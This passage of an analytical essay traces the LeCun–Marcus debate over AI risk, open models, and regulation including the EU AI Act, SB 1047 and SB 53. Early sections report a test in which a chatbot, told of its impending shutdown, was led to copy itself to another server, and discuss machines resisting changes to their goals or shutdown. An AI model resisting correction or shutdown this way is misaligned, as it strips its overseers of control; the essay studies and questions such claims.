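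LeCun's best point was that engineers can change a machine's objective directly, whereas parents and lawmakers can only influence people from outside. He wanted part of every objective to be trainable so that the machine's handlers could correct bad behavior nobody had foreseen. But Russell's reasoning applies here too. A machine pursuing a goal has a reason to prevent changes to that goal, just as it has a reason to avoid being switched off. Correction is easy while the machine is too weak to resist or does not foresee the change, but harder to guarantee after that.

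They then argued about a real case, Facebook. LeCun said the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion, which showed that designers can fix a bad objective. Russell answered that Facebook had chosen the wrong objective in the first place, for a system that was not very smart but was very powerful because it reached billions of people for hours a day. Four years later, Marcus also argued that a system can be powerful without being very smart. Both readings of the Facebook case are fair. The company did correct its objective, and its software did not prevent the change, but the correction came only after years of use.

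Bengio thought the dispute was mainly about how much risk each side would accept. He suggested that LeCun and Zador seemed satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, but that Russell was not when human survival was at stake. In a later review, TurnTrout, an AI safety researcher writing under a pen name, found a lot of confusion in the thread and warned that it might disorient newcomers.

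The coffee robot proves that the problem can arise in a model where the agent plans perfectly. The evidence on whether real systems behave this way is hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) describes a test that Hinton had summed up with the words "They want to survive like we do." Researchers had told a chatbot to promote renewable energy at all costs, then given it a company email explaining that it was about to be shut down for that reason and describing how it might copy itself to another server. Hinton defended his view with an argument much like Russell's. But a test that supplies the motive and the method provides little evidence of how often a system would come up with either by itself.

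The philosopher Maarten Boudry takes LeCun's side on this. In *What Does AI Want?*, he argues that such cases show only the appearance of deception, because nothing in an LLM's history has tied its behavior to its own survival. He concedes that the appearance can be worrying enough. A model that imitates a person who refuses to be switched off may still copy itself to another server.

LeCun ended part of the 2019 thread by saying that until someone had the beginnings of a design for autonomous intelligent machines, they were all "arguing about the sex of angels". Three years later he published such a design. It was a proposal, not a working machine, but it gave people enough to ask whether his constraints would hold.

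### Would the constraints hold?

With safety constraints added, the planning problem in LeCun's design looks like this:

choose a(1), …, a(T) to minimize the sum of C(s(t)), subject to g(s(t)) ≤ 0 at every step

As before, a(t) is an action and s(t) a predicted state. C is the state's cost, and g is a constraint whose value must not exceed zero. Before acting, the system rejects any plan that breaks the constraint, however useful the plan otherwise is. LLM developers have no comparable place to put a rule. They train the model to make bad answers less likely, but an unusual request can still produce one. If engineers could build LeCun's system, the ability to enforce rules this way would be a real advantage.

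The constraint, though, applies to the states the system predicts, which may differ from what actually happens. Suppose a household robot has the rule "never turn on the stove while a child is in the kitchen". If its cameras miss a child under the table, a plan to turn on the stove will still pass the check. The rule also doesn't cover a hot iron on the living room floor. Engineers can add a rule for irons, but only if someone thinks of that danger first.

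A planner can make such errors worse. It searches through many plans for one that scores well, and a plan may score well and look safe only because the world model is wrong about it. The more plans the planner considers, the more likely it is to find one of these mistakes. LeCun's world model is a neural network that learns from data, so Marcus's old complaint about networks outside their training distribution also applies to it.

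LeCun expects engineers to find such faults and fix them, as they did with aircraft. He admitted in 2019 that there would be mistakes, and recalled that early jetliners lost wings. Airlines could learn from crashes because each one killed a limited number of people and left wreckage to study. Learning from accidents works for AI as long as they are similarly limited and easy to notice. Aviation also has regulators who must approve an aircraft before it carries passengers. According to Digital Watch, LeCun has compared the future risk of AI to that of flying, with careful engineering and regulation keeping it low. That comparison is consistent with his support for product rules, but it is a weak argument for leaving safety to engineers.

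Even a sound design protects people only from the machines that use it. Bengio asked in 2019 how anyone could guarantee that nobody would release a dangerous system out of foolishness or greed. He and LeCun returned to the subject in a 2023 online dispute reported by VentureBeat. Bengio said that researchers still did not know how to make powerful AI safe, and likened publishing such systems to handing out dangerous weapons. LeCun rejected the comparison, arguing that people design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. But users may not share the designers' intentions, and if a company published an objective-driven system in full, anyone with the skill could remove the constraints.

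In November 2023, LeCun and Hinton were arguing about whether deep learning systems understand anything. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, Marcus reluctantly sided with LeCun on that question, but wrote that on risk and regulation LeCun had no plausible argument, "just a hope". This is too harsh, since LeCun had a design and reasons for thinking it would help. But he had not yet built it, and his case for staying calm now depends on it eventually working.

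### Is the harm from weak systems limited?

A critic could raise a different objection to Marcus's argument, that weak systems do limited damage and a free society already has ways to deal with it. Customers abandon a product that embarrasses them, victims sue, and insurers raise their prices. Meta withdrew Galactica three days after its release because of public criticism, without any regulator's help. A review before release would delay good products along with bad ones, and patients who could have used a helpful medical chatbot would be harmed by the delay without knowing it.

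The objection is strongest when users can see the fault and are harmed by it themselves, as with Galactica. It is weaker for fraud, because the victim of a scam written by a chatbot is usually not the chatbot's customer. The developer therefore loses no business when the scam succeeds, and a court may struggle to trace the message to a particular model. Russell similarly argued in the 2019 thread that a government can measure and tax pollution, but that it is very hard to put a price on the manipulation of what people believe and want. Facebook maximized clicks for years, which suggests that companies may be slow to correct this kind of harm.

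Even a weak agent could do great damage in a few minutes if it had access to a power grid or a bank's payments, and a lawsuit afterwards would not undo it. An objector can reply that sensible firms won't give an unreliable agent such access. Some of the dispute is therefore about companies and their incentives rather than about AI, and Marcus has a much lower opinion of companies than his critics do.

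A commentary in Fortune (2026) raised a harder problem for his conclusion. To certify an AI system in advance, a regulator would have to foresee every harmful task it might receive, every setting it might work in and every tool it might use. Some of those tools won't exist when the system is tested. The commentary instead proposed a safety management system, the airlines' term for their continuing process of finding and correcting hazards.

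Marcus cannot easily dismiss this, because he has said since the 1990s that neural networks fail unpredictably in unfamiliar situations. If he is right, a regulator can learn little from good test results about situations the test left out. Even for familiar situations, a test has to be very large. If reviewers ask a chatbot 10,000 medical questions and find no dangerous answers, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate of such answers is below about 0.03%. At 50 million questions a day, that would still allow up to 15,000 dangerous answers daily, and the calculation assumes that real users ask the same kinds of questions as the reviewers.

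A review can still catch common faults, and it makes the company do the explaining. A regulator can also limit what it approves, for example by allowing a chatbot to answer questions but not to write prescriptions. Such limits fit Marcus's own premise about power better than a single verdict on the model does. He had also asked the Senate for monitoring and recalls, so the Fortune commentary is mainly an argument against relying on a review alone.

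Marcus doesn't think that worrying about one danger has to distract from others. When a Google researcher suggested ranking AI against other dangers, he replied that doctors should work on sepsis even though it kills fewer people than cancer. He called current LLMs a "dress rehearsal" for later machines that might be harder to control. On this view, an agency that learns to supervise chatbots will be better prepared for whatever replaces them, including the machines LeCun hopes to build.

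### The Munk Debate

LeCun defended his position before a large audience on 22 June 2023 at the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which attendees vote before and after each debate. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat". Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued for it, and LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against it.

LeCun and Mitchell argued the same side of the debate for different reasons. According to von Wendt's (2023) summary in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, Mitchell thought AI would remain below human level for a long time and that fears of extinction had no scientific basis. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible in the foreseeable future, though important elements were still missing, and said people would keep it under control. If AI advanced much faster than expected, this would undermine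 Mitchell's main argument but not LeCun's. Von Wendt, who believes the risk is serious and admits his bias, thought this difference might have helped LeCun and Mitchell's side by making LeCun look like the moderate.

LeCun put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at about the chance of an asteroid wiping us out, which Tegmark took to be 1 in 100 million. The exact number and the period it covers matter little here. If the probability that very capable AI arrives is, say, 90%, the chance that we then lose control of it and that this leads to catastrophe must be about 1 in 90 million. The safety case for a machine that nobody has built can't support so much confidence. LeCun could argue against restricting research now with the much weaker claim that the risk is small enough to manage as the technology develops.

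Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system then failed, so the organizers asked for the second vote by email. Von Wendt first reported 61% to 39%, which he took from the video. One of his readers later gave the tally on the debate's website as 64% to 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a swing of three percentage points and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, since the series awards victory to the side that gains votes.

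LeCun's team won because the vote moved three points in its favor, although almost two thirds of the voters still disagreed with it. Nobody has published how many people answered the emailed poll, and the change could easily reflect who replied.

### What scholars made of the dispute in 2025

By 2025 philosophers and social scientists had begun to study these disagreements more carefully. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues (2025) noted that doubts about existential risk had appeared mostly in the popular media and received little rigorous study. They reconstructed three common arguments: that talk of extinction distracts from present harm, that human failings rather than AI are the real danger, and that people will have many chances to intervene before a catastrophe.

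LeCun relies heavily on the last of these. He expects gradual progress, trainable objectives and guardian machines to give people chances to intervene. Russell's coffee robot is a reason to worry that a capable machine would try to block those interventions. Mitchell made the argument about distraction at the Munk Debate. Marcus rejects that argument, though he is as concerned about present harm as anyone who makes it.

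Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that they fell into two groups, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. About 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

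Field's result suggests that some experts dismiss the risk without knowing the main argument for it. It can't show that learning the argument would change their minds, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. LeCun is an exception, since he had debated instrumental convergence with Russell six years earlier and remained unconvinced, but he otherwise fits the first group well. Marcus is harder to place because he sees current AI as a tool that its makers do not control well enough, and he thinks it can be dangerous without goals of its own.

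Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, both of Princeton, offered a third position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society as much as electricity did, but over decades, because people and institutions take a long time to adapt to a new method even after it works. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products with them, and getting people to adopt those products, so they don't expect a sudden advance in the laboratory to change the world suddenly. They consider superintelligence a poor guide to policy. They would rather strengthen society's ability to absorb failures and attacks, which they call resilience, than keep powerful models in a few hands.

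Like LeCun, they oppose restricting models and believe there will be time to adjust. But while he relies on a new architecture with built-in constraints, they look for safety outside the model, in measures such as email filters that stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it. They agree with Marcus that power matters more than intelligence, but conclude more hopefully that people can stay in control by limiting what AI is allowed to do.

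Narayanan and Kapoor differ most from Marcus on whether organizations will trust unreliable AI with important work. They argue that organizations are slow to do this, partly because mistakes have serious consequences and partly because regulators already watch fields such as medicine and aviation. A system would have to perform well in less important work first. Marcus sees companies rushing to connect unreliable models to everything they can. Both descriptions may be accurate for different parts of the economy, since a hospital has more to lose from a bad answer than a start-up trying to attract users.

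## 2023 to 2025: the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and open models

Soon after the two men testified, lawmakers in the European Union and California were working on rules for the large models behind products such as ChatGPT. LeCun and Marcus took opposite sides on both proposals. LeCun accepted rules for products but not for research, while Marcus wanted outside reviews before wide release. Each accused AI companies of shaping the rules to suit themselves.

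### LeCun's charge of regulatory capture

On 29 October 2023, a few days before a British summit on AI safety, Max Tegmark wrote on X that "snark and corporate lobbying" could not refute the arguments for existential risk. LeCun replied that the lobbyists were on Tegmark's side. He accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of trying to "perform a regulatory capture of the AI industry", according to the news site DailyAI. He also said that Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were giving ammunition to people who wanted to ban open research.

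The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Safety rules bring fixed costs, such as lawyers, testers and paperwork. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $5 billion and half from a start-up with $10 million. A large company might therefore welcome a rule it finds tiresome, and exaggerate a danger to get it. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, told an Australian newspaper that some large companies were exaggerating the dangers of AI to avoid competing with open-source models.

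Hassabis said he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Hinton said he had left Google to speak freely about extinction, which does not fit the idea that companies invented the fear. LeCun seems to have accepted that Hinton and Bengio were sincere, since he described their help to the lobbyists as inadvertent. But if some people believe in the danger without profiting from it, LeCun still has to answer their arguments, whatever Altman's motives are.

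LeCun feared capture mainly because he believed that if regulation killed open-source AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control what he called "people's entire digital diet". On 31 October Mozilla, the organization behind the Firefox browser, published the Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness, with LeCun and Ng among the signatories. The signatories acknowledged that people could abuse open models, but said that the same was true of proprietary ones and that public access and scrutiny made technology safer. They called the belief that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". They wanted openness to support independent research, public accountability and competition from newcomers.

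A scientist who has a model's weights can study its internal workings and repeat an experiment years later, even if the company has replaced the model. LeCun had already told the Senate how open models help small firms. The Decoder reported that critics worried the same access would help people spread disinformation or prepare cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

Hinton mocked the case for openness by proposing to open-source nuclear weapons too, since the good guys would always have bigger ones. No language model of 2023 was remotely like a nuclear weapon, but the joke shows that LeCun's argument depends on the worst use of a model being bearable, because only then do the benefits of access outweigh the dangers. LeCun believed this of LLMs because he thought them weak, so here his doubts about capability directly support his policy. The signatories did not say at what point a model would become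 too dangerous to publish.

### Europe argues over foundation models

In 2021 the European Commission proposed an AI Act that sorted systems by their use. It would place heavy duties on software that screens job applicants and almost none on spam filters. General-purpose models, which European lawmakers also called foundation models, fit this scheme badly because customers can build both products on them. The European Parliament therefore wanted duties for the models themselves. Under its draft, independent experts would test a model before it went on the market and regularly afterward, according to The Innovator's *The EU AI Act’s Endgame*.

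In November 2023 Germany, France and Italy unexpectedly rejected this plan, according to Meyer's *Europe’s quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt* (2023). Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023) reported that they preferred codes of conduct with no sanctions at first. Their joint paper, quoted by TechInformed, placed the inherent risks "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". LeCun drew a similar distinction between products and research, and on 1 November he singled out "arbitrary limits on computation levels" as a kind of research rule he opposed.

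Arthur Mensch of Mistral AI, a French company that makes language models, compared foundation models to the programming language C (quoted in Willison 2023). People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than regulate the language, and Mensch thought they should treat foundation models the same way. The comparison works for a model's harmless uses, but a language model can write malware on request for someone who cannot program, which C cannot do. Whether the model does so depends partly on how its maker trained it.

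LeCun joined Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, and more than 150 researchers and executives in warning that Europe would overregulate generative AI and kill innovation. Several newspapers published their article. O wrote separately that the rules could be the final blow to European technological independence. By then O was advising Mistral, and Marcus remarked that O had arguably reversed his position on regulation.

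Marcus wrote to European leaders on 20 November, three days after OpenAI's board threw the company into chaos by dismissing Altman. Marcus (2023) argued that companies with such conflicted governance could not be trusted to regulate themselves, and asked the leaders not to "gut the EU AI Act". He also signed two open letters with Bengio, Hinton and others. The signatories argued that only a model's provider knows its training data, its safeguards and its likely weaknesses. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot cannot repair a fault in the underlying model, and unless the provider fixes it, thousands of customers would face the same fault separately. The signatories estimated that rules for providers would affect fewer than 20 organizations in the world.

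This is a good answer to the claim that all the risk lies in applications, but it does not show that providers can control everything. They may not know that a customer has connected the model to a hospital's prescriptions. The answer is also weaker for open models, because outsiders can examine and change their weights, although the training data may remain secret. Marcus accepted that heavy duties could hurt small companies. He called a tiered law, with the greatest burden on the largest companies, the "obvious and correct compromise".

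### What Europe adopted

The negotiators agreed on a tiered law in December. LeCun complained that they had added the rules on foundation models late. Marcus (2023), in *Meta’s Chief AI Officer is lying about the EU AI Act*, replied that the French government had proposed to cover such models in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT appeared. Marcus was right about the date, though calling LeCun's statement a lie assumes that LeCun knew about the earlier proposal. LeCun had a better case on the compute threshold, which entered the text only near the end of the negotiations.

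In its final form, the Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10^25 computing operations, though a provider can contest this.

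Providers of free and open-source models do not have to supply the documentation, but they still owe the copyright policy and the data summary. They lose the exemption if the model has systemic risk. A common rule of thumb shows where the line falls:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. The rule is crude, because a smaller model trained on better data may be more capable, but a company can calculate its model's compute before training begins.

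Each man got part of what he wanted from the Act. It exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, as LeCun wanted, but it also uses the kind of computing threshold he opposed and requires companies to notify the Commission once they know a model will cross it. Marcus got binding duties for providers and the tiers he had favored, but not the outside review, because providers carry out the required tests themselves and need no license to release a model.

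The duties took effect on 2 August 2025. That July, Meta refused to sign a voluntary code of practice that explained how to comply with them, although OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand information from a provider, order it to reduce a risk or withdraw a model, and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. BABL AI's *France, Germany, and Italy Reach Agreement on AI Regulation* notes that the codes of conduct the three governments wanted now exist alongside enforceable rules.

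### California's SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, sponsored a California bill that went further than the European law because its duties began before training. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing power to train. Anyone else who adapted such a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer responsible for the new version.

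Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, build the ability to shut it down and write a safety protocol. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or "materially enable" a critical harm, and keep records of its tests detailed enough for others to repeat them. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks on infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million in damage, and equally grave crimes by a model acting with little human supervision. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained.

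Lovely (2024), in *California’s AI Safety Bill Is a Mask-Off Moment for the Industry*, reported that LeCun had asked in June whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry". He predicted that Meta would be fine but AI start-ups would "just die", because they and academic researchers depended on open models. Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, counted him among critics who found the bill vague and objected that it regulated models rather than their uses. These critics feared that developers would be liable for how customers used or modified a model. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, sympathized with the aim of accountability but noted that public bodies and coalitions of researchers also train large models.

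The threshold weakens LeCun's prediction. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model at the time, was trained with less than half of the 10^26 operations needed for the bill to cover it, so start-ups could have gone on building on it. His prediction was more plausible for later models. The bill would have made developers test for the risks of modifications, including the removal of safeguards. Because the publisher of an open model cannot supervise what others do to their copies, a cautious company might have kept its next model closed.

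The critics also had reason to complain about the drafting. Read literally, the definition of a modified model covered some copies fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million but left out those fine-tuned for less. The legislators probably did not intend this, and it left developers unsure which copies they had to worry about.

Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would devastate open source. In an open letter to her, Marcus replied that the requirement did not apply to copies outside the developer's control, and the bill's final text confirms this. He added that companies able to spend $100 million on training were "not exactly 'little-tech'". His defense of the bill depended on it leaving most open development alone. He accepted open release within the bill's limits but did not offer Li a general rule for deciding when a company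 should publish weights.

LeCun's low opinion of LLMs is not by itself an argument against SB 1047. If a model was too weak to enable mass casualties, its developer could have reported this in the assessment and released the model. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The developer of a weak model would therefore have faced little more than legal uncertainty and the cost of tests and audits. These burdens are a fair objection, but their size depends on the wording of the law as well as on what LLMs can do.

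A reader commenting on one of Marcus's essays made a different objection. The reader argued that by treating LLMs as potential weapons, the state would certify the industry's hype and help it sell its products. This might persuade many people who share Marcus's doubts about LLMs, but requiring a test does not imply that the product will fail it, and a developer whose model passed would have had to disclose how modest the model's dangerous abilities were.

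### Marcus's support and the companies' opposition

On 15 August a committee of the state Assembly weakened the bill, partly at Anthropic's request. The company had asked that penalties apply only where a violation caused harm or an imminent risk, and that the bill not create a new state agency, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40*. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Developers also no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.

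In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus wrote that the changes broke his heart. He thought the new standard was weak, and that rich companies might ignore it and leave their lawyers to deal with the consequences. He also found the bill too narrow because it addressed catastrophes but left out bias, defamation, disinformation and most of the other harms he had described to the Senate. He wanted a federal law as well, and agreed with the industry that a patchwork of state laws could stifle AI.

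Marcus still supported SB 1047, mainly as a deterrent. Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, had told him that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary law but that many did not know it. Marcus also valued the bill's protection for employees who reported dangers. He feared that if it failed, legislators would conclude that the big technology companies always win.

Marcus exaggerated when he wrote that the state could basically use the bill only after something very bad had happened. The Attorney General could still have asked a court to stop a violation or sought a penalty for an imminent threat to public safety. His doubts about the penalties were better founded. The maximum penalty for a model that cost $100 million to train would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, although the state could also have sued for damages.

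Even before the amendments, SB 1047 was much milder than what Marcus had proposed to the Senate. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill had no licensing system and did not require companies to ask a government agency for permission to train a model. Outside auditors would have checked each year whether a developer had met its duties, but the developer would have judged whether a new model was safe to release.

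The companies LeCun had accused of seeking regulation did not behave as his theory predicts. Amodei said in June that the kind of regulation in SB 1047 was premature, though Anthropic warmed to the bill after the amendments. Google opposed it, and in August so did OpenAI, which argued that the federal government should handle such risks. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator had registered lobbyists working on the bill. If the companies LeCun accused wanted expensive safety rules to keep out competitors, SB 1047 was a good opportunity to support them. Their response is evidence against the simple version of his charge, but it does not clear them, because they may have hoped for a federal law that suited them better.

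Marcus thought big companies were blocking safety rules to protect themselves, whereas LeCun thought they were using such rules to block competitors. Marcus noted that Altman had praised regulation while standing next to him in the Senate, and wrote that Altman's team had meanwhile worked to weaken the EU AI Act. *Time* had published documents in June 2023 that support this. Marcus also took LeCun's concern seriously, and had warned the senators in 2023 that burdensome rules might do little except keep out small companies.

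Readers of Marcus's newsletter argued over whether "regulatory capture" could describe companies getting rules removed. One wrote that there can be no capture without regulation. Another answered that Europe's largest AI companies were in effect writing the law when they got a section removed. In the strict sense, capture protects established firms from competitors, while removing a rule often helps newcomers too, though the public can lose in either case.

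### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law for only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, according to *Newsom vetos ‘well-intentioned’ AI safety bill* (Washington Examiner, 2024).

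Newsom's second reason resembles LeCun's principle of regulating uses. His first reason is a problem for LeCun because it implies that a better law would cover more models, including small open ones. Both reasons also fit Marcus's 2023 argument that the danger of "mediocre AI" depends on what people connect it to. A threshold based on computing power is a poor measure of that danger. Marcus could reply that a partial law was better than none while Congress did nothing.

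Newsom asked a group of experts to help prepare a replacement. Li, whom Marcus had criticized for offering no concrete alternative, became one of the group's leaders. Wiener then wrote SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report on new models when they release them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and send it confidential summaries of any catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. Developers with revenue below $500 million have lighter duties. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, late changes limited some categories of incident to those that caused actual harm and lowered the maximum penalty, which had been $10 million.

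| | EU AI Act, general-purpose models | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size threshold** | 10^25 operations for the stricter duties | 10^26 operations and $100 million | 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| **Main demand** | Document the model; for the largest, test it and reduce risks | Take reasonable care; do not release a model with an unreasonable risk | Publish a safety framework and report incidents |
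| **Outside check** | Commission can investigate | Annual audit from 2026 | No required audit |
| **Open models** | Less paperwork, unless the risk is systemic | Covered, but no shutdown of copies outside the developer's control | Covered, with no shutdown duty |
| **Maximum penalty** | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 10% of computing cost, then 30%, plus damages | $1 million per violation |
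| **Outcome** | Enforceable since August 2026 | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 |

SB 53 relies on disclosure. A company that publishes a poor safety framework and follows it may comply with the law, so the public learns more but gets no independent judgment of the model. This is much less than the review Marcus wanted. The law also omits the part of SB 1047 that most threatened open release, the requirement that developers guarantee reasonable care about what strangers do with their models. But it still goes further than LeCun wanted, because he wanted to regulate only products, and the duty to report on internal use applies before a model becomes one.

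### What each man stood to gain

Marcus published *Taming Silicon Valley* with MIT Press in September 2024, twelve days before the veto. Two chapters describe the rhetorical tricks he believes technology companies have used to mislead the public and the government. He also set out the national and global laws he wanted, and in the epilogue he urged readers to organize and demand them. He wrote in the book that AI was not on the best path "either technically or morally", a phrase Hoffmann quotes in *‘Not on the Best Path’*.

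Marcus's warnings also help him sell his work. He ended his essay supporting SB 1047 by advertising the book, writing that its release "could not be more timely", and asking readers to pay for his newsletter. The Atlantic's *AI’s ‘Fog of War’* (2023) reported that he had explored starting another AI company. If regulation or disappointment weakened the LLM companies, investors might take more interest in the hybrid systems he favors.

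LeCun's interest was more direct, because Meta paid him and lobbied for much the same policy. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it could give its models away and put pressure on rivals that sold access to theirs. It wrote to Wiener that SB 1047 placed "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. But people outside Meta held the same view. Ion Stoica, Matei Zaharia and other academics, 228 signatories in all, asked Newsom for a veto in *Open Letter: Please Veto Senate Bill 1047* (2024) because they expected the bill to stifle open development. Stoica and Zaharia also had an interest, because they had co-founded Databricks, which had released an open model that spring. Lovely noted that Andreessen Horowitz had invested in Li's start-up.

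Such interests are a reason to check what people say, especially where we have to take their word for it. LeCun's job at Meta mattered when he described how carefully the company had tested Llama 2, because senators could not easily verify his account. Anyone could check his claim that SB 1047 would kill start-ups against the bill's thresholds, regardless of who employed him. Similarly, Marcus's income from criticizing AI companies is a reason to look for other evidence about their lobbying, but it has no bearing on whether a hospital can repair a fault in someone else's model.

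Both men have sometimes answered an argument by attacking the motives of the person making it. In 2025 LeCun wrote that Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who warned about AGI while trying to build it, was either dishonest or suffering from a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. Marcus had complained about the same contradiction a year earlier. Neither man addressed Anthropic's argument that powerful AI is coming anyway and that companies worried about safety should be among those building it. That argument could be right even though it suits Anthropic.

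## 2024 to 2026: how the claims about capability fared

Both LeCun's calm about LLMs and Marcus's worries about them depend on how well the models perform. Each man has made claims about their performance that are specific enough to date and check. Marcus has made far more, because he publishes a list of predictions every year and grades it himself. The table shows how the main claims stood in late 2026.

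| Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, March 2022 | Deep learning is "perhaps" approaching diminishing returns from scaling | Mostly right about scaling alone; wrong if it meant that progress would stall |
| Marcus, March 2024 | No GPT-5 that year, or a disappointing one | Right |
| Marcus, April 2024 | No AI smarter than any one human by the end of 2025 | Right |
| Marcus, January 2025 | No single system will do more than four of the ten Brundage tasks by the end of 2025 | Right by his own count |
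| Marcus, July 2025 | GPT-5 will blow minds but will still hallucinate and make stupid errors | Wrong on the first part, right on the second |
| Marcus, end of 2025 | No AGI in 2026 or 2027 | Open |
| LeCun, January 2022 | No model trained on text will learn that an object on a table moves when the table does | Wrong |
| LeCun, 2023 to 2026 | LLMs cannot plan | Wrong for some games and software tasks; open for the physical world |
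| LeCun, January 2025 | Within three to five years, LLMs will no longer be the core of AI systems | Open until 2028 to 2030 |

### Diminishing returns

Around the end of 2024, Marcus told Hoffmann that the big companies were not getting the results they expected from pure scaling, which means enlarging a model without changing the method. A few months later, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that investors had put about half a trillion dollars into the idea and that it had failed to produce AGI.

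In January 2026, Semafor's *AI ‘godfather’ LeCun slights Meta’s superintelligence chief Wang* (2026) called this opinion "more or less consensus". Dario Amodei of Anthropic was less ready to give up on scaling. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) reports that in a podcast that February he returned to his 2017 hypothesis that clever new methods matter much less than computing power, data and the length of training.

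In one sense the returns had been diminishing all along. The curve that OpenAI published in 2020 has roughly this form:

prediction error ∝ (computing power)^(−0.05)

Each successive cut of about 11% in the error takes ten times as much computing power as the one before. Both sides could accept that, but they disagreed about whether these steady cuts would keep producing new abilities. Marcus's 2022 essay didn't name a test result that would settle the question.

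In late 2024 the companies changed their method and began selling "reasoning" models, such as OpenAI's o1, which write out their working at length before they answer. Developers train these models partly on mathematics and programming problems, where a computer can check the answers and reward correct ones. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, Marcus partly foresaw the results. He suggested, with low confidence, that the year might bring no leap across the board, but models like o1 that would be good where developers could create high-quality synthetic data and only slightly better than GPT-4 elsewhere.

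The gains in those favored areas were large. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few colored grids and applies it to a new one. Scores rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. In August 2025, Marcus had cited GPT-5's poor result on this test as evidence that OpenAI had made little progress.

On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, the best score rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026. The two scores are from slightly different tests, because Epoch found many errors in its original 50 problems and replaced them with a corrected set of 43. A high score shows that a model can find definite answers that a program can check, which is different from proving a new theorem. When a company announces that its model has proved one, the claim is unverified until mathematicians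 or proof-checking software have checked the proof.

Marcus's 2022 forecast was therefore right about the method but a poor guide to the pace of progress. He has since complained that people misread "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" as a claim about AI in general when he meant pure scaling. The text supports him, though the title he chose invites the broader reading.

### GPT-5 and the problem of vague forecasts

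The release of GPT-5 tested Marcus's claims more directly. In July 2025, about two weeks beforehand, he published seven predictions in *What to Expect When You’re Expecting … GPT-5*. He wrote that the model would make stupid errors that were hard to anticipate, hallucinate fluently, and reason unreliably about the physical world, and that developers would be unable to connect its output reliably to other software. He had copied nearly every word from his Christmas 2022 essay about GPT-4, changing the 4 to a 5, because he expected the same problems to remain.

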